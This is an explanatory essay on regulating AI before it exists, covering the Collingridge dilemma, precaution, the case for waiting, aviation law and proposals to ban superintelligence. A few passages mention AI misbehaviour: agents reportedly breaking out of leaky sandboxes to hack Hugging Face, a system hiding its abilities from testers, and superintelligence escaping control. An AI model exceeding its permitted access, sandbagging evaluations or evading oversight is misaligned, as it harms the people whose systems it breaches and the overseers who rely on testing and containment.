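# Regulating AI That Does Not Yet Exist: Whether It Can Work, and When Rules Favour Bad Actors

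## What it means to regulate a technology before it exists

Anticipatory regulation means making rules for a technology, or for one capability of a technology, before it exists. People have argued over such rules for cloning, nanotechnology and climate engineering, and now argue over them for artificial intelligence, where no company has yet built the systems that cause the most worry. A legislature has to state what the law covers, who must obey it and what they must do, without an example of the technology to examine. How hard that is depends on how far the technology is from existing and which legal tool the legislature picks.

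### Three degrees of "not yet existing"

A technology may not yet exist in any of three senses, which the history of nuclear weapons illustrates. Its principle may be unknown. In 1930 nobody knew of a process that could release the energy of the atomic nucleus on demand, so a law on atomic bombs would have regulated a fictional device. The principle may also be known before anyone has turned it into a device. By 1940 physicists had split uranium and understood how a chain reaction might work, but no one had built a bomb. Finally, devices may exist but lack a capability that people expect of later ones. In 1950 the United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs, but nobody knew whether either could make the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

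Engineers use a finer scale, the technology readiness levels, which run from the observation of a basic principle to a system proven in use. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) puts driverless cars at level 6 in 2007, when prototypes drove in a contest run by an American military research agency, and at level 7 to 8 by 2015, when some US states allowed tests on public roads. Policy debate often starts at much lower levels. Bioethicists already dispute the effects of growing human foetuses outside the body, which medicine cannot yet do. No government has the capacity to watch and score everything its citizens do, but the European Union still moved to ban such scoring.

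Anyone regulating a technology before it exists has to guess both what it will be and what effects it will have. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, concludes that detailed assessment of consequences suits mature technologies, and that in the early stages it is more useful to examine the promises and assumptions of the people promoting the technology. However, De Jong adds that even an unlikely scenario may deserve serious attention if its possible impact is vast.

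The AI debate has moved along this scale. For a long time it concerned general-purpose machines that nobody had built, although researchers understood some of the principles. Rahwan and colleagues recall that experiments on how people cooperate with autonomous software looked highly speculative until ChatGPT, and the agents that followed it, put such software into daily use. Now that general-purpose models exist, the dispute has shifted towards what later ones will be able to do. But people still disagree about whether superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of mental work, will come from extending present methods or needs a principle that nobody has found. Lawmakers can study today's models as early versions of superintelligence if present methods lead there, but may draw the wrong lessons from them if a new principle is needed.

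### The tools, and what each takes for granted

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy can restrict an activity or enable one by creating incentives or the right conditions. Most of the tools below restrict or burden developers, but building up an agency's expertise does neither, at least at first.

| Tool | What the lawmaker does | What the lawmaker must assume |
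|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids anyone to build or use the technology | A legal text can pick out the thing to forbid, and its dangers outweigh its uses |
| Licence | Forbids it without official permission | A text can pick out the activity, and officials will have a test that tells safe from unsafe |
| Trigger | Writes a duty that stays dormant until a stated condition holds, such as a test result | Some measurable sign will appear before the harm does |
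| Disclosure duty | Makes developers report what they build, test or discover | The lawmaker can say who must report, and those developers will notice the danger |
| Liability | Makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards | Victims can trace the harm to someone, and that party can pay |
| Agency expertise | Pays for public staff, research and testing | Very little about the technology, but the government will have time to use what its staff learn |

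A ban, such as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is the hardest kind of rule to draft, because its drafters must describe the technology and judge it in the same text. Liability requires no forecast, because a court can wait for an injury and then determine who caused it. But liability works poorly against harm that exceeds the total assets of the company responsible, which is the kind of harm that makes people want to legislate early.

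Lawmakers can also combine tools. For example, a licensing law might apply only above a compute threshold, a legal cut-off in the amount of calculation that a developer uses to train a model. Lawmakers can also move from one tool to another as evidence comes in. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls. This approach suits a danger that becomes apparent gradually, but it is much less useful against one that goes from faint signs to disaster in a single step.

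### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of why timing is hard in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people need to know what those effects will be and have the power to change the technology, and that they seldom have both at once. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

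Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but no one could have foreseen the smog or the lead in the petrol. Today the damage is obvious, but change is very difficult because other technologies have come to depend on the car, so changing one means changing many. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson adds a political reason, which is that once a technology is widely used, more people have an interest in keeping it.

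Genus and Stirling complain that the responsible-innovation literature constantly mentions Collingridge's dilemma but engages little with the rest of his argument, which contains his answer. He saw no hope in better forecasting. He argued that because people make decisions about new technology in ignorance, they should prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A mistake should be quick and cheap to discover, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to undo. In practice this means keeping several technical options open and, where nobody can say what a remedy would cost, choosing the option with low fixed costs. It also means being wary of projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, features Collingridge found in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle.

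The advice applies to laws as much as to machines. A statute that lapses after five years is easier to correct than a treaty that can be amended only with every signatory's consent. The advice can also be a reason to restrict developers, because once a company has released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot recall the copies.

Croy objects that correctability costs money and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring it either. And when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible path may be more reasonable. Croy proposes a modest fix. People can usually predict a little, and they should make sure that some of the options under development are easy to correct. De Jong raises a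 separate objection, that flexible design cannot remove a danger that lies in the core capability. A large quantum computer could break some of the encryption now in use, however adaptable its design.

Societies have also managed new technologies better since 1980 than the dilemma would suggest. Parson finds that they handled risks fairly well when the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, since "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". They also coped when a few competent organisations ran the dangerous facilities, as in civil aviation, and when the risk arose in research that public funders could halt. They did worse with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, such as the damage refrigerant gases did to the ozone layer, and with technologies whose effects depend mostly on how people choose to use them. Parson places AI in a still harder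 group, "weakly defined" technologies, whose names cover so many different activities that a rule easily covers too much or too little. For these he recommends earlier and broader controls that expert agencies can tighten or loosen as they learn, and he admits that this would shift some power from elected bodies to technicians.

### The pacing problem

Collingridge's difficulty would remain even if parliaments could pass a law overnight, because they would still not know what to put in it. Legal scholars describe a separate difficulty, which they call the pacing problem. Technology changes faster than law, so legislators can fall behind even when they know what rules to write. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and slow courts facing technologies that develop ever faster, which leaves some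 problems under rules that no longer fit them and others under no meaningful rules at all.

Regulating early can also produce rules that don't fit the technology. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed mandates may freeze early assumptions into law. European lawmakers tried to avoid this in the EU's AI Act of 2024 through what they call future-proofing. The Act regulates uses and effects rather than particular techniques, provides for updates, and sets up "sandboxes" in which developers test systems under official supervision. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) presents the Act as an answer to Collingridge, early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to let innovation continue. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in mid-2024, very few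 of them from industry. The specialists broadly agreed that the durability of AI rules would depend more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on their scope or technical detail. By late 2025 the European Commission had already proposed loosening some of its digital rules.

### Precaution, weak and strong

If the knowledge will come too late, perhaps lawmakers should not wait for it. This is the reasoning behind the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against grave harm. The principle developed in environmental law, and its versions differ widely in what they require.

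Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in 1992 as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The 1998 Wingspread Statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network promotes, takes the strong version and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, rather than on the public. Sunstein borrows a list of versions from the lawyer Richard Stewart. The weakest only permits regulation under uncertainty. Others require safety margins or the best available technology, and the strictest prohibits an activity until its proponent shows that it poses no appreciable risk.

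Sunstein accepts the weak version, which he considers close to a truism. He argues that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every course, including doing nothing, carries some risk and is therefore forbidden. Nuclear power is one of his cases, and figures in Parson's article support his point. The United Nations estimates that the 1986 Chernobyl accident will cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, though estimates vary widely. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused about 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. A regulator who blocked reactors out of caution and got coal plants instead would not have made anyone safer.

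Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof is useful in practice because it makes firms research the dangers of what they sell. This is a good answer for a chemical already in the laboratory, but a weaker one for a machine that nobody has built, because its proponent has nothing to test. Requiring proof of safety then amounts to a ban.

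### Who obeys, and who gains

Any regulatory tool works only through the people who respond to it, and they differ. A careful actor is a developer, researcher or defender who obeys the rules and spends money on safety. A careless actor, which may be a company or a state, takes more risk than others but intends no harm. A malicious actor means to do harm with the technology. The term "bad actors" usually covers both the careless and the malicious, although the same rule can affect them quite differently. For example, the threat of a ruinous lawsuit may well make a careless company with assets to lose more cautious, but it will hardly deter a terrorist group.

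A rule can fail through selective compliance, where careful actors obey it and the others ignore it, or through leakage, where the restricted activity moves to places or people the rule does not reach. Carvão and colleagues note that firms facing heavy regulation may shift their work to laxer jurisdictions.

Critics of regulation say that bad rules also benefit established companies that want protection from competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the industry it regulates, because a few firms with a great deal at stake will lobby harder than millions of consumers who each have a little at stake. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it can happen without bribery if regulators depend on the industry for expertise. Businesses can also use precaution against competitors. Sunstein mentions European farmers who invoked it against American rivals,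 who were more likely to grow genetically modified crops. A company that gains in this way may be perfectly careful, so evidence that a rule protects large firms is not by itself evidence that it helps dangerous ones.

### Four positions

People who accept most of this background still disagree about what to do. Some would wait, because they think lawmakers can write good rules only for systems whose harms they can observe. Others would impose rules on developers in advance, because they expect the worst harms to be irreversible or to come too fast for a later law to prevent them. A third group would prepare without restricting anyone yet, by building expertise, collecting information and drafting duties that take effect only if a specified event occurs. Some warn that rules made in advance favour bad actors, because careful developers will obey them and fall behind those who do not.

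## The case for waiting until the technology is here

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued about AI risk since the 2000s. He expects AI to become a large part of the world and to deserve a fair amount of effort when it does, but he disputes that the effort should come early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with a group that researches the future of AI, he gave two general reasons for leaving a distant problem alone. People will know more about it later, and they will have more to spend on it if they save their resources. He allowed for exceptions, such as an early moment when a small effort has a large effect, but thought that anyone who claims an exception should have to argue for it.

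Hanson's third reason is that engineers need a detailed plan to work out how a machine might fail. The designers of a nuclear power station can imagine accidents that have never happened because they have such a plan. They ask which strut might break or which pipe might burst, work through the combinations, and change the design where the result is worst. Someone with only an abstract description of a future machine can't do this, because the description doesn't specify the parts.

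Hanson illustrates the point by imagining people in the year 1000 being asked to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They might have founded a scholarly field to study nuclear conflict, but its members would have had nothing useful to study for more than nine centuries. Even if someone had guessed that two rulers could both gain from a treaty against building some terrible weapon, they would have had no way to act on the guess. Hanson concludes that people should build a field shortly before they need it.

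Hanson is talking mainly about research and public attention, but his argument applies at least as strongly to legislation. A premature statute wastes its drafters' time, just as a premature paper wastes its author's, and it also binds other people.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues for waiting in his September 2024 essay *AI, Society and Democracy: Just Relax*. It appeared in *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on AI and democratic government from Hoover and other Stanford bodies. Cochrane claims that educated commentators have never foreseen the social and political effects of a new technology, and cites movable type, the steam engine, the airliner, birth control and social media. In passages that Sooran reproduces in *Cochrane's Law*, Cochrane also imagines a safety regulator in 1910 trying to write the rules for a Boeing 737, and doubts that the official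 could have done it without killing air travel. The actual rules came from decades of experience, and in his view "there has always been time to learn". He adds that governments have done great harm by acting on vague fears, for example by holding back genetically modified crops and nuclear power.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, also compared AI to aircraft. He told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that regulating the leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. In the same interview, reposted by Today in the Markets, he said the debate about existential risk was premature until someone had a design that could rival a cat at learning. 21st Century Chronicle quotes another version, in which LeCun imagines asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet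 safe. Nobody could have answered, yet engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. He objected in particular to rules on research. In PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, he calls regulating AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive" and accuses its supporters of seeking regulatory capture.

### Lumpiness, the exception Hanson allows

Hanson does describe a situation in which waiting would be a mistake. It depends on what he calls lumpiness, meaning whether progress comes in a few large jumps or many small steps. His former co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected an extreme jump known as "foom". In this scenario, computers improve slowly and remain rather stupid until one system suddenly becomes able to overpower everyone else. Nobody could predict that moment or affect the outcome after it, so any useful work would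 have to happen early. Hanson accepts that this conclusion follows from the scenario, but he thinks the scenario is unlikely.

Lumpiness matters so much to Hanson because it affects the chance that human-level AI will arrive soon. Suppose it is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it arriving next year is 1 in 200, and Hanson agrees that half a per cent is high enough to justify doing something now. Suppose instead that it requires 100 steps in sequence, each taking two years on average but varying at random. The average total is still 200 years, but slow and fast steps largely cancel out, so the total will typically miss the average by only about 20 years, and the chance of completing all 100 steps in the next decade is practically nil. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but it gives the margin Hanson mentions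 in the interview, about 10 per cent either way.

Hanson's evidence for small steps comes from the history of innovation. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with no single jump making up much of the total gain. Citations to academic papers follow the same distribution in every field, and the most-cited papers receive a small share of them. Hanson granted that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, was a large single advance, but he found it no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He said he would change his mind if a better overall design were found to make an AI system ten or a hundred times as capable as its rivals, because one team could then leap ahead in a way that a 10 per cent gain would not allow.

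The citation data are the weakest evidence here. They measure how researchers distribute credit, which may have little to do with how much a discovery improves a machine, and Hanson himself says fields may differ in some more fundamental way that citations miss. The locomotive data are better evidence because they measure performance.

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) expects that, if progress is smooth, AI will develop like earlier broad technologies such as energy and transport. Many competing suppliers would gradually improve their systems, and customers would deal with most problems as they appear. A taxi company, for example, would quickly notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to waiting passengers. Hanson compares an AI seizing control of a company or an army to a human coup, which societies already have ways to guard against. Where a loss of control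 might injure bystanders, as with cars or aircraft, he would rely on liability and liability insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and object to treating AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species.

### The argument in five premises

Hanson, Cochrane and LeCun each stress different points, but together they supply an argument with five premises:

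1. People will understand a technology's harms much better once it exists.
2. Useful safety rules need a concrete design to work from.
3. Resources saved now will buy more safety later, while early rules may block real benefits.
4. Progress comes in small steps, so serious harms will show up on a small scale first.
5. Lawmakers will still be able to respond at that point, and will do so.

Anyone who accepts all five should wait. People who reject the conclusion usually accept that knowledge will improve but disagree with Hanson about the speed of progress or the reliability of governments.

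### How much knowledge a rule needs

People will almost certainly know more later, but they may not need to know very much to write a safety rule. Cochrane's examples concern the broadest effects of technology, such as whether the industrial revolution advanced or hindered democracy, which he points out historians still dispute. A safety rule depends on much narrower predictions. In 1910, anyone could see that aeroplanes crashed and that untrained pilots made crashes more likely, even though nobody could have foreseen package holidays.

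Sooran turns Cochrane's essay into a law that forbids regulating a technology without "sufficient experience to understand its full impact". Taken literally, it would rule out factory safety rules even today, because people still dispute the full impact of factories. Cochrane's standard is lower, since he asks for a concrete understanding of the problems, which a legislature can have long before it understands the technology's full impact.

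Cochrane's case for relaxing also depends on his own forecast. After arguing that nobody can predict where technology leads, he writes that AI "will follow the same path" as looms, cars and aeroplanes. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about a new technology.

One of his targets is the economist Daron Acemoglu. In a passage that Reason's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints from the essay, Acemoglu argues that because disruption has unforeseen consequences, society urgently needs to consider how the next wave could affect its institutions. Sooran calls this a non sequitur, since it tells people to predict the unpredictable. But people can prepare for a surprise without predicting it. Ships carry lifeboats even though no captain knows where the ship might sink, and Collingridge meant his advice to prefer correctable decisions for people who cannot forecast.

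The essay also makes an exception that weakens the case for waiting more seriously. Cochrane believes that a human-engineered virus almost certainly caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and he says that gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, "was the one needing regulating". The origin of the virus remains in dispute. But if he is right, the rules should have come before the pandemic, when scientists understood the technique but had not yet experienced the disaster. On viruses, then, Cochrane supports waiting until the technology exists, but not until it causes harm.

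Cochrane was just as firm in July 2026, after sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers signed a statement on AI and the economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) presents the statement as a warning of a transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. In the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, a podcast recorded about a week later, Cochrane objected that the signatories wanted to steer AI while admitting they did not know what it would do. He said economists should first document a market failure, then show that a rule could fix it, and then consider how the rule itself might fail. Governments can react to job losses "in real time", he said, and "you have to wait and see".

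This advice is most persuasive about jobs. Unemployment shows up in monthly statistics, and a government can pay benefits or fund retraining after it rises. The delay hurts people, but a remedy is still possible. Jobs were not at the top of Cochrane's own list of dangers, though. He ranked "unknown unknowns", for which monthly statistics are little help, well above cyberattacks and similar risks.

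### What aviation law did before the jet

The United States passed an aviation law before jets existed, although both aviation comparisons imply that early regulators could have done nothing useful about later aircraft. The Air Commerce Act of 1926, passed the year after LeCun's imaginary regulation of jets, required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as fit to fly and set rules for air traffic. The first jet aircraft, the German Heinkel He 178, flew thirteen years later, in August 1939. The first jet airliner, Britain's de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952.

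By then, regulating jets didn't require a special law, because they were aircraft and the existing requirements for licences and certificates already applied to them. To that extent the history counts against LeCun, since lawmakers who knew nothing about turbojets had set up a system that could deal with them.

LeCun could fairly answer that Congress regulated aircraft that already existed. The Wright brothers had flown in 1903, so by 1926 Congress had more than two decades of crashes to learn from. The Act contained no standards for turbine blades, and Congress would almost certainly have got them wrong if it had tried to write them. Cochrane could say the same of the 737, since regulators learned from experience most of what they later required. *Clear of Conflict*, a law review comment on the later crashes of the 737 MAX, describes the present Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the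 product of nearly a century of legislative reforms.

Both sides are right about the history because a technical requirement and the system that administers it can begin at different times. The National Academies' *Type Certification and Rule Making* describes how the FAA separates the two. The agency sets standards through rule making, and in type certification officials check a manufacturer's new design against the statute and the standards already in force. The manufacturer supplies the concrete design that Hanson says safety work needs, and the law requires an official to check it before passengers board.

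In 1954 two Comet airliners broke apart in the air after metal fatigue cracked their pressurised cabins. Britain had certified the aircraft as airworthy, so early aviation law did not prevent the deaths, and no lawmaker of the 1920s could have specified the right fatigue test. But the authorities could withdraw the certificate and ground the fleet while investigators found the cause. Without a certification system, they would have had to create that power during the emergency.

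The Act shows that a law can be useful for a technology that did not exist when the law was passed. Its example suggests regulating existing systems in terms general enough to cover their successors, but it does not support writing detailed rules for machines that nobody has designed.

How well this works for AI depends on how much future systems have in common with present ones. LeCun thinks they will have little in common. According to *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that future robots would need an entirely new kind of AI that predicts what to do next much as people do. But aviation law survived the turbojet, which was also a new kind of engine, because the main danger, a crash, stayed the same. A general duty to test AI systems for weaknesses that hackers could exploit might survive a change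 of method in the same way. Unlike an aeroplane, though, an AI system might deliberately hide its abilities from the people testing it, and the duty would then be less useful.

LeCun now includes standards in the comparison. He said in Seoul that AI development would be safer than building jet aircraft if developers had proper safety standards. Governments enforce many aviation safety standards by law.

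### A century to go

The value of saving resources depends on the length of the wait. At a return of 5 per cent a year above inflation, a million dollars grows to about 130 million in a century, which makes almost any early spending on a danger that distant look hasty. In a decade it grows to only about 1.6 million, a modest gain, and an agency that has saved its budget for those ten years still lacks experienced staff, which money alone cannot buy.

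In 2019 Hanson expected the longer period, with human-level AI probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He had asked experienced researchers how far their own specialties had come in twenty years, then projected that rate forward. His interviewers said that many researchers gave shorter estimates, and he agreed that 40 or 50 years was a common answer. He did not trust those answers because they changed with the wording of the question. Surveyed researchers put the date when most people would lose their jobs about twice as far away as the date when computers would be able to do almost everything. He thought that people are overconfident about abstract, distant questions and more realistic about problems they have struggled with for years.

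Seven years is too short to test Hanson's forecast of a century, but much of his reasoning has aged badly. He argued from the rate of past progress, a history of AI booms that had faded, and his impression that experienced researchers uniformly said "we're not close". That impression no longer holds. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses an explosion in AI revenue, a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and signs that AI may be starting to build itself. It also notes that AI still struggles to run a business, and offers four reasons why long timelines remain possible. Even LeCun, who said in Seoul that present AI merely reproduces knowledge humans have accumulated, made an exception for mathematics and for software development, which is part of AI research.

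By Hanson's reasoning, early work is more valuable if the technology is expected sooner. He told AI Impacts that the time to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it, and he called it crazy to start ten or a thousand times too soon. If the need is ten years away and training experts takes ten years, the right time to start is now. In 2019, he also thought that between 10 and 100 people should keep thinking about the abstract problem, and he suggested a system for tracking progress so that everyone else would know when to begin.

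### Small harms first

Most technologies fail on a small scale before a large one. Hanson's example is the car. Each crash is local and kills few people, so societies could wait for crashes and then decide how to respond. He doubts that many AI problems will be different, and expects to see concrete signs of trouble before it is too late to act.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that in this and similar incidents the agents had done exactly what their operators asked. He called their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, "leaky and horribly designed" and said the incidents were "totally preventable".

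This is roughly what Hanson predicted, a limited failure in a real system with a cause that engineers can find, so it supports waiting for evidence. But for this kind of harm, that evidence now exists, because agents have already broken into another company's systems. LeCun's explanation strengthens the case for acting. If many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, as he says, that is a good reason for outsiders to inspect their sandboxes.

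It is less certain that worse dangers will also give notice, even if progress is smooth. Lumpiness describes the size of the steps, but lawmakers also care about their speed. The 100 steps that take two centuries at two years each would take just over eight years at one month each, without any large jump. LeCun argued in Seoul that a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take over, because AI advances gradually in many fields. Gradual progress makes a surprise less likely, but it would not help a legislature much if the whole process took less time than passing and enforcing a law.

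Harm can also rise suddenly while an AI system's abilities improve gradually. If a system gets slightly better each year at helping a malicious actor design a virus, attempts may fail for several years before one works, even if the system improved no more in that last year than in the others.

### Whether lawmakers will act in time

The aviation record casts some doubt on Cochrane's claim that there has always been time to learn. In 1973 the US National Transportation Safety Board again recommended that airliners carry a device to warn pilots who were about to fly into the ground. The FAA replied that the system was not yet perfected and would cost $11,000 per aircraft, and that the question needed further study. On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Washington Monthly (1979) reports that the FAA adopted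 the requirement two weeks later. The same article complains that even repeated mid-air collisions had produced no effective response, partly because private pilots and airlines wanted different things.

The authorities had the evidence, technology and legal power to act before the Dulles crash, but they acted only after it killed 92 people. Aviation could survive learning this way because no single crash threatened more than a few hundred people. Accepting the same delay for AI means assuming that its first serious failure will be about as limited.

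Another worry is that restraint becomes harder to impose as the technology improves. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, addresses people who would stop development only once AI matches humans, some of whom want human-level AI to help with safety research first. Dickens accepts that an international pause would be difficult at any time, but thinks it would be harder then than now, which fits the Collingridge dilemma.

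Hanson sees a political danger in the opposite direction, which is that people may stop listening to warnings. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that it is time to colonise space, and he thinks people may therefore ignore them when it finally is. Warnings about robots go back at least seventy years, and he fears that people will ignore AI risk in the same way, especially when a few cautious experts have many thousands of excitable supporters. This had not yet happened in autumn 2026. Forlini, who agrees with LeCun that the warnings are frightening people, describes the public as thoroughly scared. But fear can fade if several years pass without a disaster, and a government that plans to wait for clear evidence will need voters who are still willing to believe that evidence.

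## The case for binding rules in advance

Hanson's case for patience assumes that AI will cause small harms first and that people will learn from them. Those who want binding rules in advance accept that societies usually learn this way, but argue that it can't work for a harm that leaves nobody to apply the lesson. Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should prohibit it now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent.

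### Harm that nobody can undo

After the Comet crashes, officials could ground the rest of the fleet, but they may have no such option with a superintelligence that has escaped human control. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly involve a much weaker system, because a superintelligence would not make the clumsy mistakes that give people a chance to shut it down. The website accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares.

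Harm can also be irreversible without a rogue machine. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that a capability is extremely hard to withdraw once it has spread. Even before release, a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under great pressure to use it, and other people will be tempted to leak or steal it. Aguirre therefore wants governments to decide before anyone builds the system, and he calls building first and judging the safety afterwards "a dangerous road".

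Compensation after the fact cannot remedy harm on this scale. In Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball argued that ordinary liability law already covers a company that recklessly releases a harmful system. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and opposes a ban. Tegmark, an MIT physicist who supports one, asked whom the company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball conceded the point and agreed that rare but enormous risks are a classic case for preventive policy. But he disputes the evidence for extinction, because he thinks nobody has convincingly explained how it would happen.

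So the two men agree about what irreversibility would justify, and disagree about whether this particular irreversible harm is likely enough to act on.

### The 2025 statement

Aguirre and Tegmark help lead the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. On 22 October 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is both a broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures, according to its website.

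The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and Daron Acemoglu, the economist whom Cochrane criticised. Others are Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser; Prince Harry; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Most of these people have no special knowledge of AI, so the list is better evidence of a broad political coalition than of the danger.

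*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, also reports a national poll that the institute released with the statement. In the poll, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark inferred from the second figure that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which goes further than the poll does, because someone can dislike the status quo and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

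Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That understates how demanding the first condition is. Hinton and Bengio also signed, but LeCun, who shared a prize with them for the same work, considers an AI takeover science fiction. If these three cannot agree that the danger exists, scientists may take a very long time to agree that it has been removed.

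The signatories could answer that this is why they want a ban, since a company should not be free to risk everyone's lives while experts are divided. Their opponents would put the burden of proof on those who want the ban. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interviewer who accepts strict controls on nuclear weapons tells the AI researcher David Krueger that the danger of more intelligent software is not self-evident. The interviewer thinks that whoever wants to intervene must make the case when basic freedoms are at stake. Either rule favours one side while experts disagree, since developers may go ahead if the burden is on their critics, but a determined minority of experts can stop them if it is on the developers.

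Miotti's June essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), explains how governments would enforce a prohibition, which the statement leaves out. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement with inspections. He thinks this is practical because so few companies supply the necessary hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the machines that print them, and most of the designs come from Nvidia. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from satellites. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with export controls and sanctions.

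A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that Britain begin with a domestic ban and then recruit other states. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American ban would also direct the government to seek international cooperation, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### A description instead of a forecast

Hanson argued that safety work needs a concrete design. Supporters of a ban can agree, because his point applies to an engineer who has to make a machine safe, whereas a legislature only needs to describe the machine to forbid it. Similarly, a town council can keep a fireworks factory away from a school without predicting how a fire would start.

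Aguirre's description uses three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Many useful systems have only one to a high degree. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent at a single task, and a driverless car acts on its own but only drives. Aguirre considers the combination of all three the most dangerous. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* set out rules that tighten as a system acquires more of these properties. Several of the rules depend on a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough.

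| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | A safety case approved by national authorities, for some uses |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus proof that people can control the system and switch it off |
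| Above a cap on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre's proposed cap is 10²⁷ calculations for training a model and 10²⁰ a second for running it, and it would stand until an international agreement raised it. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, no model had used that much computation in training. An inspector can check such a number without deciding what intelligence is. Aguirre admits that the cap is imprecise, since computation only roughly indicates what a system can do, and capability only roughly indicates risk.

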